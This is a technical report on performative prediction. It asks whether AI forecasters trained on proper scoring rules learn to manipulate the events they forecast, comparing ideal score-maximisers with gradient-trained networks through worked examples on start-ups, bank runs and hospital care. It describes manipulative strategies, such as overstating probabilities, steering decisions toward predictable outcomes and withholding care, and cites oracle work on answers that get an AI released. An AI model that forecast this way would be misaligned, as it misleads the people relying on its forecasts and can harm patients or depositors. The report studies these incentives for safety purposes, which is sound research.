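# Do Trained Predictors Learn to Manipulate What They Forecast? Ideal-Agent Incentives and Gradient Training Compared

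## Forecasts that change what they forecast: the terms and one worked example

Some forecasts change the events they are about. If a navigation app tells everyone leaving a concert that the side road is quickest, the side road jams. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, readers may take their money out and cause one. Machine-learning researchers call it performative prediction when a forecast, or the choice of predictive model, changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise.

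A forecaster who can influence events can earn a better score by making them easier to predict. A perfect maximiser of forecasting scores would sometimes do this, even if that meant announcing a probability it knew to be wrong. Today's AI forecasters are neural networks rather than perfect maximisers. Developers train them through a very long series of small adjustments, which may or may not find the same strategy. In this report, ideal-agent analysis means working out what a perfect maximiser of the training score would do, without modelling how the system is trained. It is far from obvious when this analysis correctly predicts what a network learns.

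The question now has some practical importance. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that gives a language model about 500 questions each evening on events due to resolve the next day, looks up the answers, and uses them to update the model. Forecasts can't affect the outcome of most such questions, such as one about the highest temperature in Dallas, but they might affect others if people act on them. The essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a forecasting AI already on public sale, which took five minutes and $8 of credits to answer a question about the common cold. Its author expects businesses to consult such systems before starting a new line of products. The forecasts are also good enough to deserve attention. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots finished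 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### Scores and training

A probability forecast is a number p between 0 and 1 attached to an event. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a score, and the most common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which in its "higher is better" form is

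S(p, y) = −(y − p)²

A forecast of 0.9 scores −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the usual benchmark for no skill as the score from answering 50% to every question, which is 0.25 in the version without the minus sign and −0.25 here.

Suppose the event has probability q whatever the forecaster says. The expected Brier score then works out to

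−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and is zero only when p = q. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and under it a forecaster scores best on average by reporting its true belief, as long as the forecast doesn't influence the event. The log score, another proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, since a forecast of 0 for something that then happens scores minus infinity. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the log score is the usual training objective of large language models with its sign reversed.

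A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input (such as a question and some news articles) into an output (such as a probability). To train one, developers define a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are bad, such as the Brier score with its sign flipped. They then compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each parameter were changed slightly. A gradient update moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure then repeats, often millions of times, without ever comparing all possible forecasts and picking the best.

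In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output and receives a numerical reward for it, and the updates make well-rewarded outputs more likely. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the goal as choosing a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. A policy that achieves this is called optimal, but the definition doesn't include a method for finding one.

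Developers train AI forecasters with both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), supervised training fits the forecasts to labelled answers, while reinforcement learning optimises the expected reward of whole sampled attempts and so may also change the intermediate steps a model takes to reach its forecast. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, and its main experiments reward a forecasting agent with the negative Brier score minus a penalty for badly formatted answers. The training questions had already resolved, so the agent's forecasts could not influence the outcomes. In FutureWorld, by contrast, the events are still open when the model makes its forecast.

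### When the forecast moves the event

The theory of proper scoring rules depends on the assumption that the forecast does not influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, find this assumption spelled out in a 1956 paper by McCarthy and note that most later work has kept it. Without it, the forecaster has no single probability q to report, because the probability of the event depends on the report. Let the response function f(p) be the true probability of the event once the forecaster has announced p.

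A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is accurate after its own influence is counted. Fixed points are the natural standard of honesty here, but where an ordinary forecasting problem has one honest answer, there can be several fixed points or none. Oesterheld and colleagues give a made-up response function for the bank run with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Any of these forecasts would turn out to be right, but the results for the bank would be quite different. In a stylised Covid example from Boeken and colleagues, every forecast is wrong. If the forecast probability of high cases is above one half, the government imposes distancing, which keeps cases low. Otherwise it does nothing, and cases soar.

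The score-maximising forecast is the one with the highest expected score once its influence is counted. Researchers call it performatively optimal and call a fixed point performatively stable, though they usually apply these terms to whole models rather than single forecasts. In the terms of Kehrenberg and colleagues, a stable model is the best available model for the data that its own deployment produces. An optimal model achieves the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data that it would itself produce. Checking stability requires only one model and the data it produced, whereas checking optimality also requires knowing how the world would have responded to every other model. This is hard to establish in a training process that has deployed only a few models.

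### A worked example

Suppose a widely read forecaster publishes the probability that a start-up will close its funding round, and investors pay some attention. Let the response function be

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

If the forecast is zero, the start-up has a 30% chance, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the true probability by five points. This function belongs to a family used in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the blog post that Oesterheld and colleagues later developed into their paper. Solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p gives a single fixed point, 0.6. If the forecaster says 60%, the chance is 60%, and the expected Brier score is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24.

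For any other forecast, average the score over the two outcomes:

−f(p)(1 − p)² − (1 − f(p))p² = −f(p) + 2p·f(p) − p²

Putting in 0.3 + 0.5p for f(p), the squared terms cancel and what remains is

−0.30 + 0.1p

The expected score rises linearly with the forecast, so the best-scoring forecast is 1.0. When the forecaster announces 1.0, the start-up has an 80% chance, and the expected score is −0.20. This is better than the honest forecast's expected score, even though the forecast of certainty is wrong one time in five.

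With f(p) in place of q in the earlier formula, the expected score is still a penalty for inaccuracy plus a penalty for unpredictability. The gain arises because the forecaster can now affect both.

| Forecast p | True probability f(p) | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
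| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 1.0 loses 0.04 in accuracy but gains 0.08 from reduced unpredictability. The blog post compares this to a trader who already owns many securities that pay $1 if some candidate wins. If buying one more at a slight loss makes the win more likely, the purchase can pay for itself by raising the value of the others. A forecaster who has already said 60% has a similar stake in the event.

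The size of the distortion depends on the amount of influence and on the scoring rule. If the influence is halved while the fixed point stays at 0.6, so that f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p, the best forecast under the Brier score is 0.65, and the event's true probability is then about 0.61. With the original influence but the log score, the best forecast is about 0.82, and the true probability is about 0.71. A forecast of 1.0 would carry a 20% chance of an infinite penalty under the log score. The jump to full certainty is therefore specific to the original example, but the best-scoring forecast is somewhat dishonest in all three versions because it overstates the event's true probability.

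When the forecaster says 1.0, the event's probability is 0.8. If that probability stayed fixed, lowering the forecast to 0.8 would improve the expected score from −0.20 to −0.16. But the investors respond to the lower forecast, so the probability falls to 0.7 and the expected score drops to −0.22. Whether 1.0 is the best forecast or an overconfident one therefore depends on whether the calculation includes the investors' response. A perfect score-maximiser includes it by definition, but whether a gradient update does depends on how the developers set up the training.

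### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

A forecast of 1.0 scores best, but a network trained on the Brier score will not necessarily learn to output it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define terms for this distinction. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training experience, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

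Their simplest illustration is the test set, the data that developers hold back to measure a finished model. A model would score very well if it memorised the test answers, so it has an incentive to do so. That incentive stays hidden because developers don't train on the test set, so nothing in training pushes the model towards those answers. A closer parallel to forecasting is a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. If some users are easier to predict than others, driving the unpredictable ones away would raise its accuracy. This incentive stays hidden if the algorithm's updates ignore the effect of today's recommendations on tomorrow's audience. Adding a second layer of selection, which compares several trained copies and keeps the ones with the best results, might reveal it. Even then, the system might never pursue it, because working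 out which recommendations drive people away could be too hard or another route to a high score could be easier.

In the start-up example, forecasting 1.0 earns 0.04 points more per forecast than honesty, so the incentive to do it is present. Ideal-agent analysis can show this, but not whether a trained network will act on the incentive. More general tools of this type have the same limit. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines when an agent would use its decision to control some variable, such as a user's opinions, by a condition on all optimal policies, so the definition doesn't cover a network that training has left short of an optimal policy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists reasons why a system might fail to act on an incentive it has: too little data, too little training, too small a network, or training that settles on a mediocre solution.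 The paper adds that a system could in principle also behave manipulatively by accident, with no incentive behind it. In the start-up example, a network that forecasts 1.0 may just be overconfident.

The reason a network doesn't pursue an incentive affects what to expect from stronger systems. If the network is too small or has seen too little data, a larger one with more experience may well pursue the incentive. If the training method hides the incentive, then by Krueger and colleagues' definition no amount of capacity or experience will bring it out, although a change in the method could. The two cases can look identical from the outside, and Krueger and colleagues concede that it may be hard to tell them apart by experiment. They therefore ran their tests in environments simple enough that any revealed incentive ought to show.

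Proofs about where gradient and reinforcement-learning updates lead can partly settle whether a given kind of training reveals the incentive. Finding out whether networks then act on it requires observation, which so far has come from experiments on small learners and language models and from studies of deployed systems whose outputs feed back into their data.

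## What a perfect score-maximiser would report

As in the start-up example, the best-scoring forecast is nearly always somewhat dishonest when forecasts can influence the event. This is because of a mathematical form that all proper scoring rules share.

### Why proper scores favour predictable events

Write S(p, q) for the expected score of a forecast p when the event's true probability is q. A scoring rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function G, with slope g, such that

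S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) credits this result to Savage, who showed it in 1971 for events with finitely many outcomes, and to Gneiting and Raftery, who extended it in 2007. The graph of a convex function curves upwards like a bowl. The right-hand side of the formula is the line that touches the graph of G at p, and its height at q is the expected score. The graph never dips below this line, so the expected score can't exceed G(q), which is the expected score for reporting q. If the graph has no straight stretches, every other report has a strictly lower expected score, and the rule is strictly proper. The Brier score has G(p) = −p(1 − p) and g(p) = 2p − 1, and the log score has G(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

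An honest forecaster therefore earns G(p) on average, and G is highest when p is 0 or 1. Under the Brier score, an honest forecast earns an average of −0.25 for a 50% event, −0.09 for a 90% event, and 0 for a certain event. These differences don't affect what a forecaster reports if it has no influence over the event, because it can't change p. A forecaster with influence can raise its average score by making the event's probability more extreme.

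The scoring rule also determines which extreme has the highest expected score. Under the Brier score, accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected score. Adding one point whenever the event happens keeps the rule proper, because a forecaster without influence can't affect the bonus. But G(p) is now p², which rises from 0 to 1 as p does, so a forecaster with influence would have a reason to make the event happen.

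In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, where 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate forecasts, the Brier score ranks 10% and 90% equally and the version with the bonus ranks 90% higher. But the best Brier score comes from an inaccurate forecast. If the forecaster announces that a run is certain, the true probability is about 95% and the expected score is −0.054, compared with −0.09 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%.

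### Why the best forecast is rarely honest

Suppose the forecaster raises p slightly. With f(p) in place of q, the expected score changes at the rate

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p)

where the dashes mark rates of change. The first term is the gain or loss from moving the forecast relative to the truth. The second is the gain or loss from moving the truth. At a fixed point f(p) = p, so the first term vanishes. The second term vanishes only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event there, or if the fixed point sits at the bottom of the bowl, which for the Brier and log scores is 50%. At any other fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, the forecaster can do better by shading its report one way or the other.

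Oesterheld and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem. The first is that every strictly proper rule has it. For any such rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, we can start with a world where the true probability always equals the forecast, so that f(p) = p. Every forecast is honest in that world, but some forecast scores better than p* because the bowl of expected scores is higher elsewhere. If we change the world so that the true probability is always pulled slightly from the forecast towards p*, only p* is honest. But a small enough pull barely changes the scores, so the other forecast still scores better than p*.

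The second theorem addresses whether such cases are rare. If the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and score-maximising, because that would require an exact coincidence, which has probability zero under such a draw. Forecasts that have no influence on the event also have probability zero under this assumption, although many real questions are like that. The theorem therefore applies to events that forecasts do affect, and it leaves open whether the resulting error is large enough to matter.

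### How large the error gets

At a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1, the two terms in the rate of change must cancel, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

The error is the forecaster's influence multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the scoring rule. Let L be the steepest slope of the response function, so that L = 0.5 means a ten-point change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most five points. Under the Brier score, the error is at most L times the distance between the forecast and 50%, so it never exceeds L/2. Under the log score, it is at most about 0.22L. In the start-up example, the error under the log score is about 0.11, which reaches this limit.

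So the error is small when influence is weak, and under the Brier score also when the highest-scoring forecast is close to 50%. The forecast's distance from the fixed point is harder to control, because the bound on it is the error bound divided by 1 − L. That bound becomes useless as L approaches 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper rule can avoid this. In their illustration, the only fixed point, and so the only honest forecast, is 80%, but a forecast near zero is also almost accurate. The forecast near zero can score better because it is more extreme, in which case the forecaster reports it instead of 80%.

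They also ran simulations under the Brier score. With two outcomes and a linear response, the worst errors matched the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated response functions, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the true distribution was 0.10. The error was usually far below the bound based on L alone. Nobody knows how closely random response functions resemble the way people react to forecasts, so these figures only roughly indicate the size of the problem.

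For yes-or-no events, a better scoring rule can nearly remove the error. A rule with g(p) = e^(Kp) has g(p)/g′(p) = 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. In the start-up example, K = 50 would keep the error within one percentage point. But a small misreport when the truth is 2/3 then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much as the same misreport when the truth is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with such a guarantee, the stakes (how much score a misreport loses) vary exponentially in this way. They expect an AI trained on such a rule to forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small, because for small L the unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to L. A nearly honest forecaster also still prefers some fixed points to others. Under the exponential rule, a forecaster choosing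 among the bank's three fixed points would pick the 90% chance of a run.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Many forecasts change events only because somebody acts on them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, which is just too low to trigger the extra care and leaves the patient with a 90% chance of dying.

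The forecaster can still influence which action people take even if it is asked for one forecast per action, such as "90% without extra care, 20% with it". Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson restates. A decision-maker chooses between action A, which succeeds half the time, and action B, which succeeds a quarter of the time. They take the action with the higher forecast chance of success, and the forecaster receives the log score for that action only.

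| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | log 0.5 = −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | B | −0.562 |

The forecaster understates the benefit of the better action, A, so that the decision-maker chooses the worse one, B, whose result is easier to predict. The forecast for B is accurate, and nobody tests the false forecast for A. In the hospital example, a forecaster scored by the Brier rule would correctly report a 90% chance of death without extra care and falsely claim that extra care makes death even more likely. The hospital would then withhold the care, and the forecaster's expected score would be −0.09 instead of −0.16 for honest forecasts.

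Othman and Sandholm show that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that ignores which outcomes the decision-maker wants, makes honesty optimal for a single forecaster when the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Dropping any one of these conditions might make honesty optimal. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with showing that the decision rules that preserve honesty are those that give every action some chance of being taken. Their method divides each score by the probability of the action taken, so rarely chosen actions count for as much on average as common ones, and the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to occasionally taking a terrible action, and that very small probabilities would require enormous amounts of training data. Hudson instead proposes having several forecasters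 compete for a fixed total of points.

Boeken and colleagues separate the question of whether a correct forecast exists from the question of whether a score rewards it. They call a conditional forecast's target forecast-invariant if the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome once the condition is known. In their Covid example, no single forecast of cases can be right, but "few cases with distancing, many without" is correct whatever the government does. Their first theorem says that someone who knows only which variables affect which can be sure a correct forecast exists if and only if the condition blocks every route from forecast to outcome. A correct forecast can still exist in particular cases that don't meet this requirement, and the start-up has an honest forecast with no condition at all. But the requirement is hard to meet in practice. A bank-run forecast conditional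 on what the central bank does would not meet it if depositors also read the forecast.

Their second theorem is that ordinary proper scores can reward a false report even when the target is forecast-invariant. One remedy they offer is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a small accuracy bonus. This requires the decision-maker to spell out what counts as a good result, which Hudson considers difficult in general. The other is to estimate the penalty for unpredictability and remove it, leaving only the penalty for inaccuracy. In the start-up example, the honest forecast of 60% would then lose nothing and a forecast of 100% would lose 0.04. The Brier version of this estimate needs at least two outcomes for each condition that occurs, so it can't score a forecast of a single election.

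### From ideal forecasters to AI

The worry about AI systems predates most of these theorems. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) modelled an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, as a reward-maximiser. They assumed that at least one possible answer would get it released and earn it the highest reward. The oracle picks that answer because of these assumptions, so the model can't be evidence that a trained system would do so. They deliberately made the model pessimistic to test safer designs.

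One of their designs, the counterfactual oracle, is scored only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. They trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, where publishing a forecast changed the profit. Its error went to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6 if left alone, publishing a forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. The forecast that would have come true was 10.5. The design removes the incentive to manipulate by having the oracle predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, but most users want to know what will happen after they read it.

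Later papers describe subtler influence than escape. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with enough freedom over its wording could phrase its answer in a way that makes it come true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, applies the concern to large language models. If a model predicts a market fall and investors know it, each is better off selling, even though all would prefer prices to rise. The paper argues that a model maximising accuracy would favour highly predictable worlds, which may be bad, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

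That argument applies only if the model maximises accuracy, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* does not assume that models generally will. A model trained on historical text has never influenced its own training data, so training neither rewards nor penalises taking that influence into account. Once the model's predictions start to affect outcomes, its behaviour depends on how it generalises. Hudson lists other ways the same behaviour could arise. A network might learn to search over possible forecasts for the best-scoring one, some selection pressure other than gradient descent might favour manipulative predictors, or developers might build powerful systems without gradient updates.

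By whichever route a predictor arrives, the ideal-agent results describe it well only if four premises hold.

1. It selects its output by expected score. Even the ordinary theory of honest forecasting needs this, since, as *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* notes, a rule that is proper for someone who cares only about the average payment may not be proper for someone who dislikes risk.

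2. It counts its own influence when comparing forecasts. A system that took the start-up's chances as given would not stay at 100%.

3. It models that influence correctly. A forecaster that believed it had half its real influence over the start-up, with the same fixed point, would say 65% and collect only an eighth of the available gain. One that imagined the full influence when it had none, and the chance was 60% regardless, would say 100% and lose 0.16 points, four times what successful manipulation would have earned.

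4. It searches globally, comparing distant forecasts as well as neighbouring ones. In the bank-run example, a forecaster that started at an honest 10% and kept making small improvements to its Brier score would stop at about 3%, when the true chance of a run is about 8%. To find the higher score for announcing a certain run, it would have to consider forecasts on the far side of a wide range that score worse.

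## What gradient training on observed outcomes converges to

When a perfect score-maximiser compares forecasts, it accounts for how each one would influence the outcome. The gradient updates that developers normally use to train predictors leave out this influence, because the derivative they compute lacks one of the two terms a score-maximiser would need.

### The missing term

When the forecast p rises slightly, the expected score changes at the rate given earlier:

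g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p)

The first part is the accuracy term and the second is the influence term. To see which one training uses, we can write each in terms of the scores for the two outcomes, where S′(p, y) is the rate at which the score changes with the forecast p when the outcome y stays fixed.

Accuracy term: f(p) × S′(p, 1) + (1 − f(p)) × S′(p, 0)

Influence term: f′(p) × [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

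The accuracy term is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high. The expression in square brackets is how much more the forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. For the start-up, where f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the Brier score gives an accuracy term of 2(0.3 − 0.5p) and an influence term of 0.5(2p − 1).

| Forecast p | Accuracy term | Influence term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
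| 0.0 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 1.0 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The sum is 0.1 everywhere, so a learner that followed the sum would raise its forecast all the way to 1.0, while one that followed only the accuracy term would stop at 0.6.

Ordinary training follows only the accuracy term. The network makes its forecast, the funding round closes or fails, and the developers record y as 1 or 0. Their software then differentiates S(p, y) with respect to p, which for the Brier score gives 2(y − p). This calculation treats y as a constant, even though the forecast influenced it. Suppose the network currently forecasts 1.0. The round then closes 80% of the time, giving a derivative of 0, and fails 20% of the time, giving a derivative of −2. The average is −0.4, which is the accuracy term alone. Training therefore moves the network away from the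 best-scoring forecast and towards 0.6, and the expected score falls from −0.20 to −0.24.

Treutlein and Hudson, who co-wrote the Oesterheld et al. paper, describe this as a stop-gradient, which means treating a quantity as constant when computing an update. They point out that differentiating each observed score and then averaging gives only the accuracy term, while averaging the scores first and then differentiating gives both terms.

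A bigger network doesn't bring the influence term back, because the update to each parameter is still 2(y − p) multiplied by the rate at which that parameter moves the forecast. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, these updates hide the incentive to manipulate, and a different method could reveal it. For example, developers can estimate the influence term and add it back. Policy gradients, the reinforcement-learning updates that make sampled outputs more likely in proportion to their reward, restore the term without an estimate. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that developers who choose between training set-ups by their accumulated scores would favour those that exploit influence, even if each set-up contains a stop-gradient.

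### When training settles down

The direction of the updates doesn't guarantee that they converge. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed two procedures in *Performative Prediction*. In repeated retraining, the developer deploys a model, fits the best model to the resulting data, deploys that model, and repeats the process. Under a strictly proper score, the best forecast for events that happen with probability f(p) is f(p), so each round replaces p with f(p). The start-up forecaster's forecast would go from 1.0 to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, halving its distance from 0.6 each time. In repeated gradient descent, the developer takes only one step towards the best model for the current data before deploying again.

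Their theorem on retraining has three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere. Its gradient must change by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data. Changing the model by one unit must shift the data by at most ε. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if ε is below γ/β. For a single forecast under the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if the slope of the response function stays between −1 and 1. If any of the three conditions fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

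Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that γ/β is also the exact threshold for repeated gradient descent. They also studied the more realistic case in which the learner sees individual outcomes rather than true probabilities. A learner that updates and redeploys after every outcome still converges if influence is below the threshold. It does so at the same general rate as in ordinary training, though influence slows it down. In the start-up example, the accuracy term is 0.6 − p, half as strong as it would be if the chance were fixed at 60%. The learner can instead make many updates between deployments, which requires fewer deployments and worked better under strong influence in their simulations.

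Treutlein and Hudson give a simpler local result for a forecaster reporting one probability. If the response function's slope at a fixed point is below 1, training converges to that point when it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. The slope has no lower limit, so the result also covers strongly self-defeating forecasts. Suppose a forecast of congestion keeps drivers away, so that f(p) = 1 − p. Starting from a forecast of 0.9, full retraining would alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, whereas small steps would converge to the fixed point at 0.5.

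The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues doesn't cover neural networks in general, because a network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge without convexity, under a different assumption about how the data respond. The influence term, however, is absent whether or not training converges, because of how the software computes the derivative.

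### How far the two answers can be apart

Perdomo and colleagues show that, for losses that satisfy their conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together when influence is weak. The two can even coincide. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a traffic forecaster whose prediction of a fast trip draws more cars onto the route. Suppose the drive usually takes 30 minutes, rain adds 15, and each minute the forecast goes above 30 deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. On a rainy day the stable forecast is 40 minutes, which is exactly how long the drive then takes, so no other forecast can be more accurate. The weather and the forecast fully determine the trip's length in this model, so a score-maximiser has no unpredictability to reduce.

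With unpredictable events and stronger influence, the stable model can be the worst-scoring one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen even when the stable model is unique and both retraining and gradient descent converge to it. The start-up example has this property if f(p) = 0.125 + 0.75p, which makes 50% the only fixed point. The expected Brier score there is −0.25, while a forecast of either 0 or 1 would score −0.125. Every other forecast scores better than 50% does, yet ordinary training moves to 50% from any starting point, so it would be wrong to expect this network to learn the best-scoring forecast.

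### Regret

Online learning, another branch of learning theory, supports a similar conclusion whether or not forecasts converge. In this setting, a learner repeatedly makes a forecast, sees the outcome and updates. Its regret is the amount by which the best rival forecaster would have outscored it. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero.

When forecasts influence outcomes, we have to decide which outcomes to score the rival on. Treutlein and Hudson use the ones that the learner's own forecasts produced. Suppose a forecaster always gives the start-up 100%, and the funding round then closes 80% of the time. The forecaster scores −0.20 on average, while a rival who said 80% would score −0.16 on the same outcomes, so regret grows by an average of 0.04 per forecast. A forecaster that always says 60% has a worse average score, −0.24, but no regret, because no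 rival could do better on the outcomes it produces.

They prove more generally that, with a strictly proper score, a continuous response function and some technical limits on how much scores vary, a learner has no regret if and only if its average error, the distance between p and f(p), goes to zero. The forecasts may still move between several fixed points. If regret is instead measured against rivals that face the outcomes their own forecasts would have caused, only learners that approach the best-scoring forecast have no regret. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, Jagadeesan and colleagues defined regret this way in 2022.

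In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a stability result without assuming anything about how people respond to predictions, not even that the response is continuous. The result covers any learning algorithm with a no-regret guarantee, which includes gradient descent on a convex loss. It applies to a mixture that makes each prediction with a model chosen at random from all those deployed during training. This mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have beaten it by more than a small margin on the data that the mixture generates. For gradient descent after T rounds, that margin is at most proportional to 1/√T.

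The guarantee covers only the average over the mixture, not any one model. A guarantee for one model isn't available in general. Some problems have no single stable model. Others have one, but Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding it can be as hard as solving a class of problems that researchers believe have no efficient general solution.

### A hospital with a threshold

Sharp responses are common because people often act when a forecast crosses a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff.

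The intensive care unit in Hudson's example works in the same way. Any forecast above 70% triggers extra care, which lowers the true chance of death from 90% to 20%, so no forecast can be accurate. The score-maximising forecast is exactly 70%, with an expected Brier score of −0.13, while a forecast just above 70% would score −0.41.

Now suppose the hospital trains the forecaster with small gradient steps. Just below the threshold, the accuracy term is 2(0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4, so training pushes the forecast up. Just above it, the term is 2(0.2 − 0.7) = −1.0, so training pushes the forecast down. Hudson notes that the forecast would therefore fluctuate across the threshold and never converge. For the upward and downward steps to cancel, the forecast must spend 1.0/1.4, or about 71%, of its time below the threshold, so on average 70% of these patients die.

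This is a stable mixture in the sense of Farina and Perdomo. The forecast and the overall death rate are both about 70%, so no other fixed forecast would have scored better on these records. But the forecast is wrong for every patient, because each one's chance of dying is either 90% or 20%.

The result also depends on the training schedule. If the hospital fully retrained the forecaster on each round's data, the forecast would swing between 90% and 20%, and half the patients would get care.

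| Forecaster | Forecast | Time without extra care | Average death rate | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score-maximiser | 70% | 100% | 90% | −0.13 |
| Small gradient steps | Around 70% | 71% | 70% | −0.21 |
| Full retraining each round | 90%, 20%, 90%, ... | 50% | 55% | −0.62 |

The order of the death rates is specific to this example, and all three procedures treat deaths only as outcomes to predict. The two kinds of forecaster in the first two rows both publish forecasts of about 70%, so an observer could easily confuse them, and a forecast near a decision threshold isn't enough to show that a system is manipulating the decision. A score-maximiser would stay on the side of the threshold where care is withheld, whereas the gradient-trained forecaster would keep crossing it.

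### Which fixed point, and whether it is a good one

In the bank-run example, the response function's slope is 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 at the fixed points 10%, 60% and 90% respectively. By the local result, training can settle at 10% or 90%. It moves away from 60% because a small rise in the forecast there raises the true probability by more. If training takes small steps along the average gradient, a network whose first forecast is 50% would end up at 10%, where the bank probably survives, and one that starts at 65% would end up at 90%, where the bank probably fails. With individual outcomes and larger steps, chance events early in training could also carry the forecast across 60%.

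Treutlein and Hudson count this as a safety advantage over a score-maximiser, because the forecasts are honest and nothing in the training selects a fixed point for being easy to predict. They add that developers could limit the use of such a system to cases with a single, safe fixed point. Their argument is strongest in those cases. When there are several fixed points, initialisation and the details of training determine which one the system reaches, and these may favour a bad one.

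Suppose instead that doctors in the hospital example regard patients with forecasts above 70% as beyond help and give the extra care to everyone else. The same patients now have two accurate forecasts, 90% and 20%. A score-maximiser would choose 90%, because deaths are then more predictable and the Brier score is −0.09 instead of −0.16. Gradient training would settle on whichever is on the same side of the threshold as the network's initial forecast. If the hospital first trained the network on old records of patients who had no extra care, the forecasts would start near 90% and stay there. They would pass every test of accuracy while causing most of the deaths they predict. Perdomo and colleagues describe a milder version in lending, where a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, and the high rate makes default more likely.

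### From the training sample to everyone else

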